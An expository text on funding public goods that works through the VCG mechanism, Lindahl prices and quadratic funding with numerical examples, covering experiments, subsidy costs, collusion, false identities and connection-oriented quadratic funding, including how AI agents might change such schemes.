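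Suppose each person believes that every other person's a is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 30. With equal cost shares, the average tax is about 89 for Ana, 22 for Ben and 89 for Chi. The allocator splits each person's charge between the other two. Ana and Chi each end up paying 1,233 and Ben pays 1,133, for a total of 3,600. Chi still loses 33.

Chi might join anyway. Someone in Chi's position who knew only their own a would expect to gain about 100 on average. But anyone who did not want the project at all would expect to lose, because they would owe a share of the cost and get nothing in return.

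Honest reporting also depends on people not knowing one another's reports. If Ana found out what Ben and Chi had reported, she would report 33 instead of 30 and gain about $11. The allocator must also know what people believe about one another, which would be hard to find out in a real town. An AI agent that was good at predicting other people's reports would weaken this rule but not VCG.

### When people may refuse to pay

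The VCG mechanism suits a government better than a club because compulsory cost shares make the remaining difficulties easier to tolerate. If anyone may refuse, the allocator can't charge someone who gets nothing from the project. In the example, a person whose a is zero pays only the added amount, so that amount can't be above zero. The added amount doesn't depend on the person's own report, so it can't be above zero for anybody else in the same position either. The 1,400 that Ana, Ben and Chi pay without cost shares is therefore the most that any efficient and truthful rule can collect from them. *Mechanisms to Fund Open Source* cites a general 1998 proof of this by Vijay Krishna and Motty Perry.

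Delacrétaz and colleagues explain the shortfall with a version of Lindahl's prices. Each person has their own price for each level of funding as a whole, instead of a fixed share of every dollar, so many sets of prices can lead everyone to choose the efficient project. Ana's lowest price in any of these sets is 900. At that price, Ben and Chi pay 2,700 between them and keep a surplus of 900, the same as they could have had without her. In general, a person's lowest price equals their VCG payment, as it did for Paul and William.

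Any one person can have their lowest price if the others pay more. VCG gives everyone their lowest price at once, so the prices come from different sets and together don't cover the cost. If the builder's costs are also private, the builder must receive the full 7,200 that the project is worth to the three, to have a reason to report those costs honestly. The deficit then grows to 5,800. Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that this larger deficit disappears only when just one set of prices is possible for the efficient choice.

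Ordinary goods are easier to pay for. Suppose Paul and William each want their own copy of a book. The second copy costs 2 to make, and the first costs no more than that. The lowest price for each of them is 2, and if both pay it, the printer's costs are covered. When they share one copy, William has to pay whatever part of the cost Paul doesn't.

George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that, if people can refuse and there is no outside money, the chance of funding a project can fall towards zero as the group grows, even when the project is almost certainly worth its cost. Their result also covers rules under which honesty is best only on average, so giving up dominant strategies doesn't solve this problem.

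Suppose a park would serve a thousand people, each equally likely to value it at $10 or $30. It would cost $15,000 and bring them about $20,000 of benefit. But the allocator can't charge the people who value it at $10 more than $10. Someone who values it at $30 can claim to value it at $10, and in so large a group that claim will almost never stop the park from being built. The allocator can therefore collect little more than $10 from anyone, or about $10,000 in all.

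The town could still build the park by making people pay, finding a sponsor, fencing it off or learning in some other way how much people value it.

People who expect to lose under a rule also have a say in whether their group adopts it. Hoffmann and Renes, who ran an experiment on how groups choose between decision rules, observe that groups could in theory replace any rule with a more efficient one but often don't. *One Man, One Bid* shows that groups will accept a rule that requires payments if the money comes back to them. Voters buy votes at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought, and each receives a rebate equal to the average of what the others paid. After trying both this rule and ordinary voting in the laboratory, 90% of groups of eleven chose the bidding rule. However, because the rebates return every dollar, the rule can settle a disagreement but raises no money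 for a shared project such as a park.

### Do people see that honesty is best?

Most experiments on VCG use its yes-or-no version, known as the pivotal mechanism because people pay the tax only if their report changes the decision. The early results were poor. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) explained the rule to groups of five or ten people, each of whom knew only their own value for the project. Fewer than 10% of the reports were truthful, and people did not become more honest with practice. The false reports also cost the groups much more than the experimenters expected, for reasons they couldn't explain.

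Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggested that people can play for many rounds without learning that honesty is best, because in a yes-or-no decision a lie changes the liar's payoff only if it tips the result. If the others already want the project by a margin of 200, someone who values it at 50 gets the same result by reporting 20, 50 or 500. When Mori and Kawagoe gave people the rule along with tables of what they would earn from each combination of reports, the share of truthful reports rose from 16% to 47%.

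Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) also warn that a truthful rule can have other equilibria that lead to the wrong decision. Two people might both report values so low that neither would gain by raising their own report alone, and a worthwhile project would fail. In 2006, Timothy Cason and colleagues, including these three, compared the pivotal mechanism with a Groves rule that has no such equilibria. According to Gantner and colleagues, honest play decided 50% of outcomes under the pivotal mechanism and 81% under the other rule.

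These findings help to explain why VCG did so well in Healy's experiment, where the students chose a level of funding rather than just yes or no. When the level can vary continuously, nearly every lie costs the liar money. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chi, a report that is wrong by 1 costs $1 and one that is wrong by 10 costs $100, so people can move towards the truthful report by trial and error. An allocator that has to use VCG with people should let the size of the project vary.

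Even if people understand the rule, they may be better off without it. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that divided 80 students in Tokyo between these two rules. The students played twenty rounds in changing pairs. A project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one student in each pair and 13 to the other. Both students knew these values, and they had tables of earnings instead of an explanation of the rule.

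Under the pivotal mechanism, the project goes ahead if both students report honestly, and each owes 10. The student who values it at 13 also pays a tax of 1, which wastes half of the possible surplus of 2. The other student pays 10 for something worth 9 to them. Students chose a report that was best regardless of what the other reported 74% of the time in one role and 82% in the other. The table of earnings contained 96 bad equilibria, but no pair reached one in 400 decisions.

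Under the alternative, a voluntary contribution rule, the two students each offered a contribution and got their money back if the offers didn't cover the cost. In 78% of cases they offered exactly 8 and 12, so each gained 1. This rule produced more surplus than the pivotal mechanism and left fewer people worse off. The 2018 draft of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* found that the pivotal mechanism led to the project going ahead significantly more often, but the published version found no significant difference.

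Conditions were close to ideal for voluntary giving, because there were only two people and they knew each other's values. In a town of strangers, nobody would know that 8 and 12 were the right offers. Still, the experiment shows that the Clarke tax and the fixed shares can do more harm than the free riding they prevent, at least when a group is small enough to coordinate on its own.

### Why almost nobody uses it, and what an AI would change

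The VCG mechanism has almost never been used in practice to pay for public goods. The nearest example is Tideman's (1983) *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, which Gantner and colleagues call a kind of field experiment. Groups of 10 to 60 people used the mechanism to make decisions. It took some time but was otherwise easy to run. The result differed from that of a majority vote in about a tenth of cases, and the gain in efficiency was 2.25%. Many participants liked being able to show how strongly they felt, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote.

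Businesses have been nearly as reluctant. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, knew of no case in which anyone had used the general mechanism in real commerce, as opposed to Vickrey's simple auction. Most of the paper's objections to VCG auctions also apply to public projects, though Rothkopf suggested that computerised bidding agents might avoid some of them. Facebook has since used a VCG auction to sell advertising space, with software doing most of the bidding.

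An AI agent would help most with the work of reporting. With twenty projects whose benefits depend on one another, a complete report covers more than a million combinations. No resident would fill that in, but an agent could answer the allocator's questions as they came up. An agent would also report when the person it represents had no reason to bother, since software loses nothing by sending an honest report that probably won't matter. In one of Rothkopf's examples, a bidder who is sure to lose whenever the item is worth less than 5 to them stays away in those cases, and the seller's average revenue drops from 4.58 to 3.33. A town would face a similar problem if everyone who expected to make no difference stayed silent, because the allocator's totals would be wrong.

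Rothkopf also cites work by Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm showing that honesty stops being a dominant strategy when people must put effort into learning their own values, because how much effort is worthwhile depends on what others do. An agent reduces that effort but doesn't eliminate it as long as people have to think about what a new clinic would mean for them.

Choosing the best combination of many interdependent projects can take too much computing power to do exactly, and the proof that honesty is the best strategy relies on the allocator finding the true optimum. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* shows that, in auctions of many items, essentially all reasonable approximations break this guarantee. A stronger AI allocator could solve larger problems exactly, but where it had to approximate, the agents preparing the reports might be clever enough to find advantageous lies.

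Other objections concern trust. VCG requires people to reveal what things are worth to them, and others can use that information. Rothkopf imagines a builder who bids their true cost of $100 million under Vickrey's rule and is paid $150 million. The unions, banks and licensing boards then know that there is $50 million to bargain over. Agents could encrypt their reports, although Rothkopf knew of no practical way to do this for the general mechanism. The organiser can also cheat by inventing a bid. If the two highest bids are $15 and $10, a fake bid of $14 makes the winner pay $4 more. Using an AI allocator helps only if people can check that every report it counts came from a real person. Even then, people could still collude, since Green and Laffont proved that no Groves rule is safe from two people who coordinate their reports.

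An agent can't give its principal more money, either. Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a radio licence at $85 million but could raise only $65 million. Chi might likewise value a clinic at more than Chi could ever pay. The reasoning behind VCG assumes that people can pay as much as they report, so it would no longer apply. Honest reporting can also stop being the best strategy when decisions follow one another. A bus route's value to Ben this year may depend on whether the town will fund a railway station next year, so Ben's agent has to guess how others will report next time. The agent would probably guess better than Ben, but VCG was supposed to make such guessing unnecessary.

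Finally, someone has to raise the 2,200 that Ana, Ben and Chi don't pay, probably through a tax that discourages some other useful activity. Rothkopf points out that the usual claim that VCG is efficient leaves out this loss, and that a rule that chooses slightly worse projects but needs less outside money might be better overall.

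## Quadratic funding: subsidising many small contributions

The VCG mechanism needs everyone's full valuations before any money moves. Under quadratic funding, people give what they like to the projects they like, and a sponsor tops up their gifts. Buterin and colleagues designed it for governments and philanthropists who want to support shared projects but don't know which ones people value. Many sponsors already match donations. New York City, for example, has matched small donations to candidates for city office six to one, up to $175. Buterin and colleagues think the ratios and limits in such schemes are largely arbitrary and offer a formula to replace them.

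The allocator takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the roots and squares the total:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)².

Suppose Ana gives 900, Ben 400 and Chi 100. The square roots of these amounts are 30, 20 and 10, which add up to 60, so the project receives 60 squared, or 3,600. The three contributors gave 1,400 in total, and the sponsor adds the other 2,200.

A project with one supporter gets no subsidy, because squaring a square root gives back the original gift. If one person gives $100, the project receives $100, but if a hundred people give $1 each, it receives $10,000. If those hundred people split evenly between two projects, each project receives only $2,500, so they have a reason to stay together. Doubling every gift doubles the funding, so the choice of currency makes no difference. Anyone can propose a new project at any time, and the sponsor doesn't need a list of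 the people who would benefit.

### Why people give the right amount

An extra dollar from Ana adds more than a dollar to the project. The increase equals the total of the roots divided by her own root, which is 60/30 = 2. An extra dollar from Ben adds $3, and one from Chi adds $6. Each person goes on giving until the funding that one more dollar would bring is worth exactly a dollar to them. If V′ is a person's marginal value and c is their contribution, they stop when

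V′ × (total of the roots) / √c = 1, or V′ = √c / (total of the roots).

The right-hand side is the person's share of the total. Everyone's shares add up to one, so their marginal values add up to one dollar, which is the Samuelson condition. The derivation works whenever extra funding brings steadily less benefit and each person makes the best choice given what the others contribute, so it doesn't depend on the square-root curve.

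In the example the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the same as the Lindahl prices. But people pay these prices only on the last dollar of funding. Ana's first few dollars each bring in far more than $2, so she pays $900 in total instead of the $1,800 she would pay at Lindahl prices.

To explain the idea, Buterin and colleagues note that people may refuse to pay for a project alone but accept a 1% tax rise for it if everyone pays. The formula makes each gift work as if the others had grown in proportion. They also consider other powers, which are much worse. If the allocator raised each gift to the power 2/3, added up the results and raised the total to the power 1.5, Ana, Ben and Chi would fund only 1,400. If it added up the cube roots of the gifts and cubed the total, they would fund about 29,550.

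The three would also pay 900, 400 and 100 under the VCG mechanism without cost shares. Someone who gives r² gets the same funding and the same bill as someone who reports r under VCG, so giving a² is best whatever the others do. Chi should therefore give 100 and doesn't need to know anything about Ana or Ben.

### When the best gift depends on other people's

This match with VCG comes from the square-root curve. If the project were instead worth b ln F to each person, with b equal to 1,800 for Ana, 1,200 for Ben and 600 for Chi, the efficient level would still be 3,600 and the three would still give 900, 400 and 100 in equilibrium. But the VCG payments would be only 552, 227 and 53, and nobody could choose the right contribution without knowing what the others will give. Ana's best contribution would be 900 if the square roots of the others' contributions add up to 30, about 480 if they add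 up to 60, and 1,800 if nobody else gives.

If a contributor has to guess how much others value a project, the project gets the wrong amount. Suppose only Ana and Ben would use a project. Her b is 1,440, and his is equally likely to be 400 or 1,800. Ben knows which, but Ana doesn't. In equilibrium, she gives $900. If his b is 400, he gives $100 and the project receives $1,600, when $1,840 would be efficient. If his b is 1,800, he gives $900 and the project receives $3,600, when $3,240 would be efficient. The average loss is about $18.

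Freitas and Maldonado (2022), in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, show that the efficiency of quadratic funding can depend on whether people know one another's values. Buterin and colleagues had written that their results did not rely heavily on such knowledge, and counted this as an advantage over the Groves-Ledyard rule. Freitas and Maldonado consider a family of curves on which marginal value is proportional to 1/F^η. The square-root curve has η = 1/2 and the logarithmic curve has η = 1. If everyone's curve has the same η and at least one person's enthusiasm is uncertain, quadratic funding is efficient only when η is exactly 1/2, which they call a "knife-edge" condition.

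Quadratic funding also fails whenever people are unsure whether a project deserves any money. The first cent of a gift attracts a huge subsidy if anybody else gives, so everyone with some interest in the project gives a little just in case, and the project gets money even when it should get none.

To measure the loss, Freitas and Maldonado simulated groups of up to 200 people, each equally likely to value the project at some amount or at twice that amount. Their graphs show that the effect of population on the loss depends on the benefit curve, although they write in the abstract that the loss grows with population. When benefits tail off slowly (η = 1/4), the loss grows faster and faster. With logarithmic curves it levels off, and with η = 1.5 it eventually shrinks.

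Quadratic funding can also be compared with a planner who knows only the odds and picks one level of funding in advance. In the example of Ana and Ben, the planner would choose 2,540 and lose about $98 on average, so quadratic funding does much better. In the simulations, quadratic funding's loss approaches a quarter of the planner's when η = 1/4, and equals the planner's in the limit with logarithmic curves. When η = 1.5 and there are nearly 200 people, its loss is almost four times the planner's. A planner who knows the odds can predict a large group's total quite well, so there is less to learn from people's gifts.

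The loss also grows with uncertainty. In a two-person version, it grew as the two possible values moved further apart and was largest when they were about equally likely.

If people can see the running totals and change their gifts, they don't need to guess what others will give. Personal AI agents could make these changes in seconds. With logarithmic curves, repeated adjustments settle down. But with η = 1.5 and more than four similar people who all adjust at once, each correction overshoots by more than the last, as under Walker's rule.

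Buterin and colleagues mention another possibility, in which people state in advance how much they would give depending on what others give, and an automated system finds the equilibrium. But this brings back the incentive to lie. Suppose the system asks Ana, Ben and Chi for their b and then sets their contributions. If Ben and Chi are honest, Ana does best by reporting about 1,112 instead of 1,800. Funding falls to about 2,912 and her contribution falls from 900 to 425, but she is $94 better off because the system makes the others give more to compensate. On the square-root curve she would have no reason to lie, since nobody's gift depends on anyone else's.

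### Who pays the subsidy

Quadratic funding is a way of deciding where to send money that somebody has already raised. *Mechanisms to Fund Open Source* points out that it needs outside money whenever a project has more than one contributor. For every pair of contributors, the subsidy grows by twice the product of the square roots of their contributions. In the example, Ana and Ben add 1,200, Ana and Chi add 600, and Ben and Chi add 400, for a total subsidy of 2,200.

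Pasquini (2020) emphasises in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* that the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. If everyone gives $10, the subsidy needed rises from $900 for ten people to almost $10 million for a thousand.

Giving is voluntary under quadratic funding, but paying for the subsidy may be compulsory. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi have no sponsor and split the subsidy equally through a tax. If they ignore the tax when they decide how much to give, each owes another 733. All three still gain, but a neighbour who had no use for the project and had to pay an equal share of the tax would lose money.

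If Ana, Ben and Chi foresee the tax, they give less, because every extra dollar of subsidy costs each of them 33 cents. Once funding passes 900, another dollar is worth less than 33 cents to Chi, so Chi gives nothing and would even pay to reduce the total if the rules allowed it. Ana gives 689, Ben gives 127, and funding falls to about 1,406.

| | Gift if a sponsor pays the subsidy | Net gain | Net gain if they split it but ignore the tax | Gift if they foresee the tax | Net gain |
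|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 900 | 2,700 | 1,967 | 689 | 1,364 |
| Ben | 400 | 2,000 | 1,267 | 127 | 1,177 |
| Chi | 100 | 1,100 | 367 | 0 | 553 |
| Total | 1,400 | 5,800 | 3,600 | 816 | 3,094 |

The last column's total is higher than the 2,700 the group would gain from voluntary giving. But Ben and Chi would both be slightly better off if there were no scheme and Ana paid for a project of 900 by herself.

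Buterin and colleagues acknowledge that quadratic funding is not efficient when people take the deficit into account. They calculate that in a large society where everyone shares the cost and people can also give money to reduce a project's funding, spending stops when another dollar would be worth about $2. With a hundred people like Ana, a hundred like Ben and a hundred like Chi, the project would receive about $9 million instead of the efficient $36 million. Barring gifts that reduce funding would make almost no difference in this case.

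Their main reply is that most projects benefit only a small part of the population. If Ana, Ben and Chi were the only users of the project among 300 taxpayers, each would pay so little of the subsidy that funding would fall only to about 3,550. The other 297 people would pay about $7 each for something they don't use. Buterin and colleagues also note that the problem doesn't arise if a philanthropist pays the subsidy and the donors don't care how much money the philanthropist has left.

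### Stretching a limited pool

No philanthropist can promise an unlimited subsidy. Buterin and colleagues therefore propose a version called *capital-constrained* quadratic funding, which mixes the full formula with ordinary giving. With a mixing weight α between 0 and 1,

F = α(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)² + (1 − α)(c₁ + c₂ + …).

A gift of one dollar still adds at least one dollar to the project, so nobody has a reason to give outside the scheme. But people stop giving sooner because the subsidy is smaller. If a project has many supporters, they stop when another dollar would be worth about 1/α dollars to the group.

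With α = 1/2 and a hundred people like each of Ana, Ben and Chi, the project again receives about $9 million. With α = 1/10, it receives about $386,000, which is 1% of the efficient amount, but voluntary giving would produce only $900. The approximation is less accurate for small groups. With α = 1/2, Ana, Ben and Chi alone would fund about $1,772, of which the sponsor would pay $721. Another dollar would then be worth $1.43 to them, instead of the $2 that the approximation gives.

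If another dollar is worth the same amount for every project, the sponsor can't increase the total benefit by moving money between them. Buterin and colleagues argue that their formula comes close to this. Pasquini shows that the value of another dollar can differ considerably between projects when α is small, because the formula underfunds projects with many equal supporters relative to those with a few. If α is 1/10, another dollar is worth $5.26 for a project with ten equal supporters and $9.17 for one with a hundred. Moving a dollar of subsidy from the first project to the second would increase the total benefit by almost $4.

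A sponsor can't know in advance which α will use up the pool, since that depends on how much people give. The usual solution is to collect the gifts first, work out the full subsidy for each project, and divide every subsidy by the same number k so that they add up to the pool. Pasquini shows that this gives the same result as the mixed formula with α = 1/k, and reports that k was typically 10 to 20 on the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin in late 2020. The theory treats k as fixed, but every gift raises it slightly and so takes some money from other projects.

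*Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (Pasquini, 2022) suggests saving people's gifts for the next round and dividing only the pool, in proportion to what each project would get under the full formula. A gift then affects how the pool is divided, but may add less to a project's funding than the donor gave. Pasquini argues that this tends to make an extra dollar equally valuable in every project, but the proof assumes that everyone gives to every project, which can't happen in equilibrium.

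The result can be far from the best division. Suppose Ana is the only supporter of one project and Chi of another, with their usual square-root curves, and the pool holds $100. The best division is $90 for Ana's project and $10 for Chi's. In equilibrium, Ana pays about $80 and Chi about $38, and their projects receive $68 and $32. An extra dollar for their own project would then be worth $3.65 to Ana and $1.75 to Chi.

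### Projects that need a minimum sum

A footbridge brings no benefit until it is finished. Suppose one costs 3,600 and would be worth 3,600 to Ana, 2,400 to Ben and 1,200 to Chi. If they give 900, 400 and 100, the subsidy pays the remaining 2,200. But if each expects the others to give nothing, nobody gives, because a lone giver would have to pay the full cost. Ben and Chi would lose by doing so, and Ana would only break even.

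Buterin and colleagues suggest adding an *assurance contract*, an idea they credit to Philip Dybvig and Chester Spatt (1983). People make pledges during a set period and pay only if the total reaches the target. Ana can then safely pledge 900 before she knows what Ben and Chi will do. In 1998, Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser also promise to pay everyone who pledged if the total falls short, so that pledging is attractive even to someone who expects the project to fail.

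This solves the problem of trust but leaves room for bargaining. If Chi refuses to pledge, Ana can still save the bridge by raising her pledge to 1,600, because 40 + 20 = 60. Ana would rather do that than lose the bridge, since she would gain 2,000, and Chi would save 100. Buterin and colleagues also point out that Tabarrok's scheme can't replace the subsidy, because it depends on benefits jumping at one exact level of funding. If benefits rise smoothly, however steeply, the project can still end up with far too little money.

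### What the formula assumes about donors

The square root in quadratic funding doesn't remove the advantage of being rich, though people often call the system democratic because it favours projects with many supporters. Ana gives nine times as much as Chi and has three times the influence, exactly in proportion to her willingness to pay. *A Mild Critique of Quadratic Funding* (2019) objects that a $25 gift shows only that the donor prefers giving the money to keeping it, and concludes that quadratic funding is optimal only by its own definition of value. The essay also warns that larger sums will give people more reason to exploit the gap between what donors pay and how much they benefit.

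Buterin and colleagues had already conceded most of this by assuming that resources are fairly distributed. They can reasonably reply that ordinary giving is worse, since it leaves Ben and Chi with no influence. The essay says that voting and rating systems have similar measurement problems. A sponsor could give everyone the same number of vouchers, but if people can't spend them on anything else, they give up nothing by donating them, so their donations no longer show how much a project is worth to them.

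The derivation assumes that people count only the benefit to themselves. If Ana cares about Chi's benefit as much as her own, she acts as if her a were 40 and gives 1,600. The project then receives 4,900, and the last dollar brings the three only 86 cents of direct benefit. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that concern for others leads to overfunding in general. Weyl, who helped invent quadratic funding, now supports a modified version, CO-QF.

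The result depends on counting each person's own benefit once and leaving out Ana's pleasure at Chi's good fortune. Miller and colleagues defend this as a way to avoid double counting. If Ana's pleasure counted, the efficient amount would be 4,900.

*Informed donors.* People must also know what a project would do for them. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed funding rounds, and six complained that the formula favoured popular projects too much. One said that donors don't have time to read all the descriptions, so the result depends on how many people can remember a project's name. The sample is small and the volunteers were describing other people's behaviour, but the explanation is plausible because a funding round can easily include dozens of projects.

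Buterin and colleagues expected many people to find the formula bizarre, and suggested calculators that show how much extra funding a gift would bring. These help donors predict the subsidy, but not judge the project. Suppose a project would be worth as much to Chi as to Ana, but Chi has never heard of it. Chi gives nothing, and the formula produces the same subsidy as if Chi had no use for the project.

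## Collusion, false identities and people who care about each other

The proofs behind the VCG mechanism and quadratic funding assume that Ana, Ben and Chi are three separate people, each acting in their own interest. That assumption doesn't hold for friends, business partners or people with several email addresses. It also wouldn't hold for three people who let the same AI decide their contributions.

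### Two lies that protect each other

Suppose a bridge would cost three people 100 each. It is worth 110 to Ana, 110 to Ben and 10 to Chi, a total of 230, which is less than its cost of 300. If all three report their values honestly, a VCG allocator rejects it.

Now Ana and Ben agree to report 300 each. After the cost shares, their reports come to +200 each and Chi's to −90, so the bridge goes ahead. Under the VCG mechanism, Ana pays a tax only if her report changes the decision, and it doesn't, because Ben's +200 would outweigh Chi's −90 without her. The same is true of Ben, so neither liar pays any tax. Ana and Ben each gain 10, and Chi loses 90.

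Ana couldn't do this alone. If Ben were honest, her false report would change the decision and she would owe a tax of 80 for a gain of 10. But when both lie, neither would gain by switching to the truth, so the agreement needs no enforcement. Two people could do the same to a town of a thousand by reporting larger numbers, unless the allocator limited what they could report.

The damage is smaller when the size of the project can vary. With the usual square-root curves, equal cost shares and Clarke taxes, Ana and Ben maximize their combined gain by reporting 30 each. This raises funding from 3,600 to 4,900 and their combined gain from 3,450 to 3,600, while Chi's loss grows from 150 to 500. If Chi joins them, all three report 20. Funding returns to 3,600 and the leftover tax of 300 under honest reporting disappears, so full collusion improves on the honest result.

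### Drawing on the sponsor

Under quadratic funding, collusion and false identities usually harm whoever pays the subsidy. If Ana and Ben choose their gifts to maximise their joint gain, each gives 2,500 and the project receives (50 + 50 + 10)² = 12,100. If all three do this, each gives 3,600 and the project receives 32,400. Acting alone, Chi can pose as two people and give 100 under each name, which raises funding to 4,900.

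| | Funding | Net gain of the three | Paid by the sponsor | Value minus full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts alone | 3,600 | 5,800 | 2,200 | 3,600 |
| Chi poses as two people | 4,900 | 6,900 | 3,400 | 3,500 |
| Ana and Ben collude | 12,100 | 8,100 | 7,000 | 1,100 |
| All three collude | 32,400 | 10,800 | 21,600 | −10,800 |

In the last row, the project costs 10,800 more than it is worth to anyone. When three people raise equal gifts together, each dollar they give brings the project three dollars, so they keep giving until another dollar of funding is worth 33 cents to them. A hundred people would keep giving until it was worth one cent. The VCG mechanism without cost shares gives the same figures because it charges people the same amounts on these curves.

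Ben ends up 100 worse off in his deal with Ana unless she compensates him. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, discuss this obstacle in a related system, in which the price of votes rises with the square of the number bought. A coalition pays least if every member buys the same number, but a member who wanted few votes can then end up paying more, so they count only deals in which nobody loses. Such deals are not hard to find. Suppose two voters have 100 tokens each and care about different projects. Each can buy 10 votes for their own project, but if both put 50 tokens into each project, each project gets about 14 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) points out that this kind of deal works even when nobody can open a second account.

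False accounts cost even less. If Chi wants the project, each extra name earns Chi another 100. A fraudster can also set up a project that pays into their own bank account. Buterin and colleagues work through a case with a mixing weight of α = 0.1, in which one person poses as 20 and gives x dollars under each name. The fraudster pays 20x and gets back 0.1 × (20√x)² = 40x, which doubles the money. They conclude that the fraud needs more than 1/α identities to make a profit, which means more than ten in this case.

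That sum leaves out the other 90% of the formula, which passes gifts on without a subsidy. With it included, the fraudster gets back 58x, and two identities are enough to make a profit. Someone who gives $100 under each of two names gets back $220.

*Concave Is the New Linear* (2026) estimates the cost of such an attack by modelling five organisations whose members vote with cryptocurrency tokens. If votes were proportional to tokens, an attacker would gain nothing by splitting tokens among accounts. If votes grew with the square root of tokens, which should weaken the rich, an attacker with enough accounts could match the honest voters for between a thousandth and a four-thousandth of the money.

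Rules that make participants pay the whole cost behave differently. Under Lindahl's rule, splitting a report among several accounts leaves the total bill unchanged. Collusion even helps, because people acting separately report too little. When Ana, Ben and Chi misreported separately, funding fell to 1,111. If Ana and Ben act as a team, their best joint report is honest, funding rises to 2,500, and Chi gains too. Equal cost shares under the VCG mechanism also discourage false identities, as long as every account has to pay its share. Ana would lose 450 by posing as two people.

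### Whether a cartel holds together

Colluders under quadratic funding can gain by cheating each other, unlike the two VCG liars. Buterin and colleagues imagine a hundred people who each give $1,000 to a sham project and split what it receives. With α = 0.1, the subsidised part of the formula pays $1,000,000, so each member gets $10,000 for $1,000. If one member secretly gives nothing, the total falls to $980,100. That member's share drops by $199, but they save $1,000, so they are $801 better off, or $792 if the unmatched gifts are counted. Every member has the same incentive, so the cartel tends to break up unless it can watch its members and punish those who don't give.

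This protection depends on the subsidy being small. Under the full formula, with α = 1, the cartel would receive $10 million, and a member who gave nothing would save $1,000 but lose $1,990 of their share. Members gain by giving nothing only if α is below about a half. If a sponsor can afford the full subsidy, the cartel therefore needs no enforcement to keep its members contributing.

Repeated rounds can also hold a cartel together. Pasquini considers two founders who each have $100 to give and count whatever their own project receives as their own money. If each backs only their own project, each gets $100 back and gains nothing. If each splits the money evenly between the two projects, each project receives $200 and each founder gains $100. If only one splits, that founder loses $50 and the other gains $191. In a single round, each founder does better by not splitting, whatever the other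 does.

If there may be another round, each founder can threaten to stop sharing for good after a betrayal. Betrayal then earns $191 once, while sharing earns $100 in every round, so sharing is worthwhile as long as each round has at least a 48% chance of leading to another. Larger rings can also survive some cheating. According to Pasquini, a ring of 25 under the full formula still makes a profit if only a fifth of its members keep their promises. If a limited pool cuts every subsidy to a twentieth, about three-fifths must keep them. Pasquini also found that at least a fifth of the gifts that project teams made to other projects in two real rounds were reciprocated, though some of those teams may have admired each other's work.

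### When people care about each other

People who care about each other can produce the same result as collusion without making a deal. If Ana and Ben each care about the other's benefit as much as their own, each gives 2,500 and the project receives 12,100.

The proof by Miller and colleagues that sympathy always makes quadratic funding overspend changes one step of the usual derivation. People still give until their marginal values add up to one, but a sympathetic person's marginal value now includes part of other people's. If person i gives person j's benefit a weight of sᵢⱼ, then

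Σᵢ (Vᵢ′ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼVⱼ′) = 1.

The sympathy terms are positive, so people's own marginal values, Vᵢ′, must add up to less than one, and the last dollar brings less than a dollar of direct benefit. This happens whenever even one person cares at all about another who benefits.

Small sympathies add up in large groups. If a hundred people each care about every other member 1% as much as they care about themselves, they behave as if the project were worth almost twice as much to each of them. If each person's benefit grows with the square root of the funding, the project gets nearly four times the efficient amount.

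When the pool is limited, the extra money comes from other projects. In an example by Miller and colleagues, one project benefits two people and another benefits one person, whom many outsiders care about. Suppose the projects are a library and a theatre, all three people have an a of 10, and the theatre lover has nine devoted friends who never go there. Under the full formula, the library would receive 400 and the theatre 10,000. If people gave the same amounts when the pool was limited, the theatre would get 98% of the subsidy. But to get the most direct benefit from a fixed sum, four-fifths of it should go to the library.

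### Counting groups instead of individuals

Miller and colleagues designed *Connection-Oriented Quadratic Funding* (CO-QF) to reduce these effects. Ordinary quadratic funding adds a subsidy for every pair of contributors. CO-QF adds one for every pair of groups, as follows:

1. The allocator lists the groups that people belong to and gives each person a weight in each of their groups. A person's weights add up to one.
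2. For each pair of groups, it adds up the weighted gifts from people who are in the first group but not the second, and does the same for people who are in the second but not the first.
3. It multiplies the two sums, takes the square root and adds the result to the subsidy. Each pair counts twice, once in each order.

If each person is in a separate group, this is ordinary quadratic funding. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben are in one group and Chi is in another. If they give 900, 400 and 100 as before, the subsidy is 2√(1,300 × 100), or about 721, instead of 2,200. If all three are in the same group, there is no subsidy.

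When groups don't overlap, CO-QF treats each one as a single contributor. If the members act as one, this leads to the efficient amount of funding. Ana and Ben then do best by giving 2,500 between them, which brings the project's total to (50 + 10)² = 3,600. But if they merely belong to the same club and each acts in their own interest, Ben leaves the giving to Ana, who gives 900, and the project receives only 1,600. CO-QF therefore penalises people who agree independently, and a manager of real funding rounds complained to Miller and colleagues about this.

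The result depends on how the allocator chooses the groups. Miller and colleagues, who worked with the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin, first looked at public records of events people had attended and organisations they had joined, but only about 20% of donors had any such records. They then grouped donors who had supported exactly the same set of projects. Colluders could easily avoid being grouped together by each adding a tiny gift to a different project.

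In the chosen version, every project defines a group, and donors belong to the groups of all the projects they support, weighted by how much they give to each. Tiny gifts to other projects now count for little. But everyone who supports a project is in that project's own group, so a donor who supports nothing else attracts no subsidy for it, whether they belong to a cartel or honestly care about only that project.

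An earlier, even stricter formula took an extra square root of gifts from people with links to the other group, so the subsidy grew more slowly than the gifts even when a whole group gave more. In practice, the groups overlapped so much that this affected nearly every gift, and all projects received similar amounts. People at Gitcoin worried that good projects no longer stood out, and Miller and colleagues gave up the guarantee.

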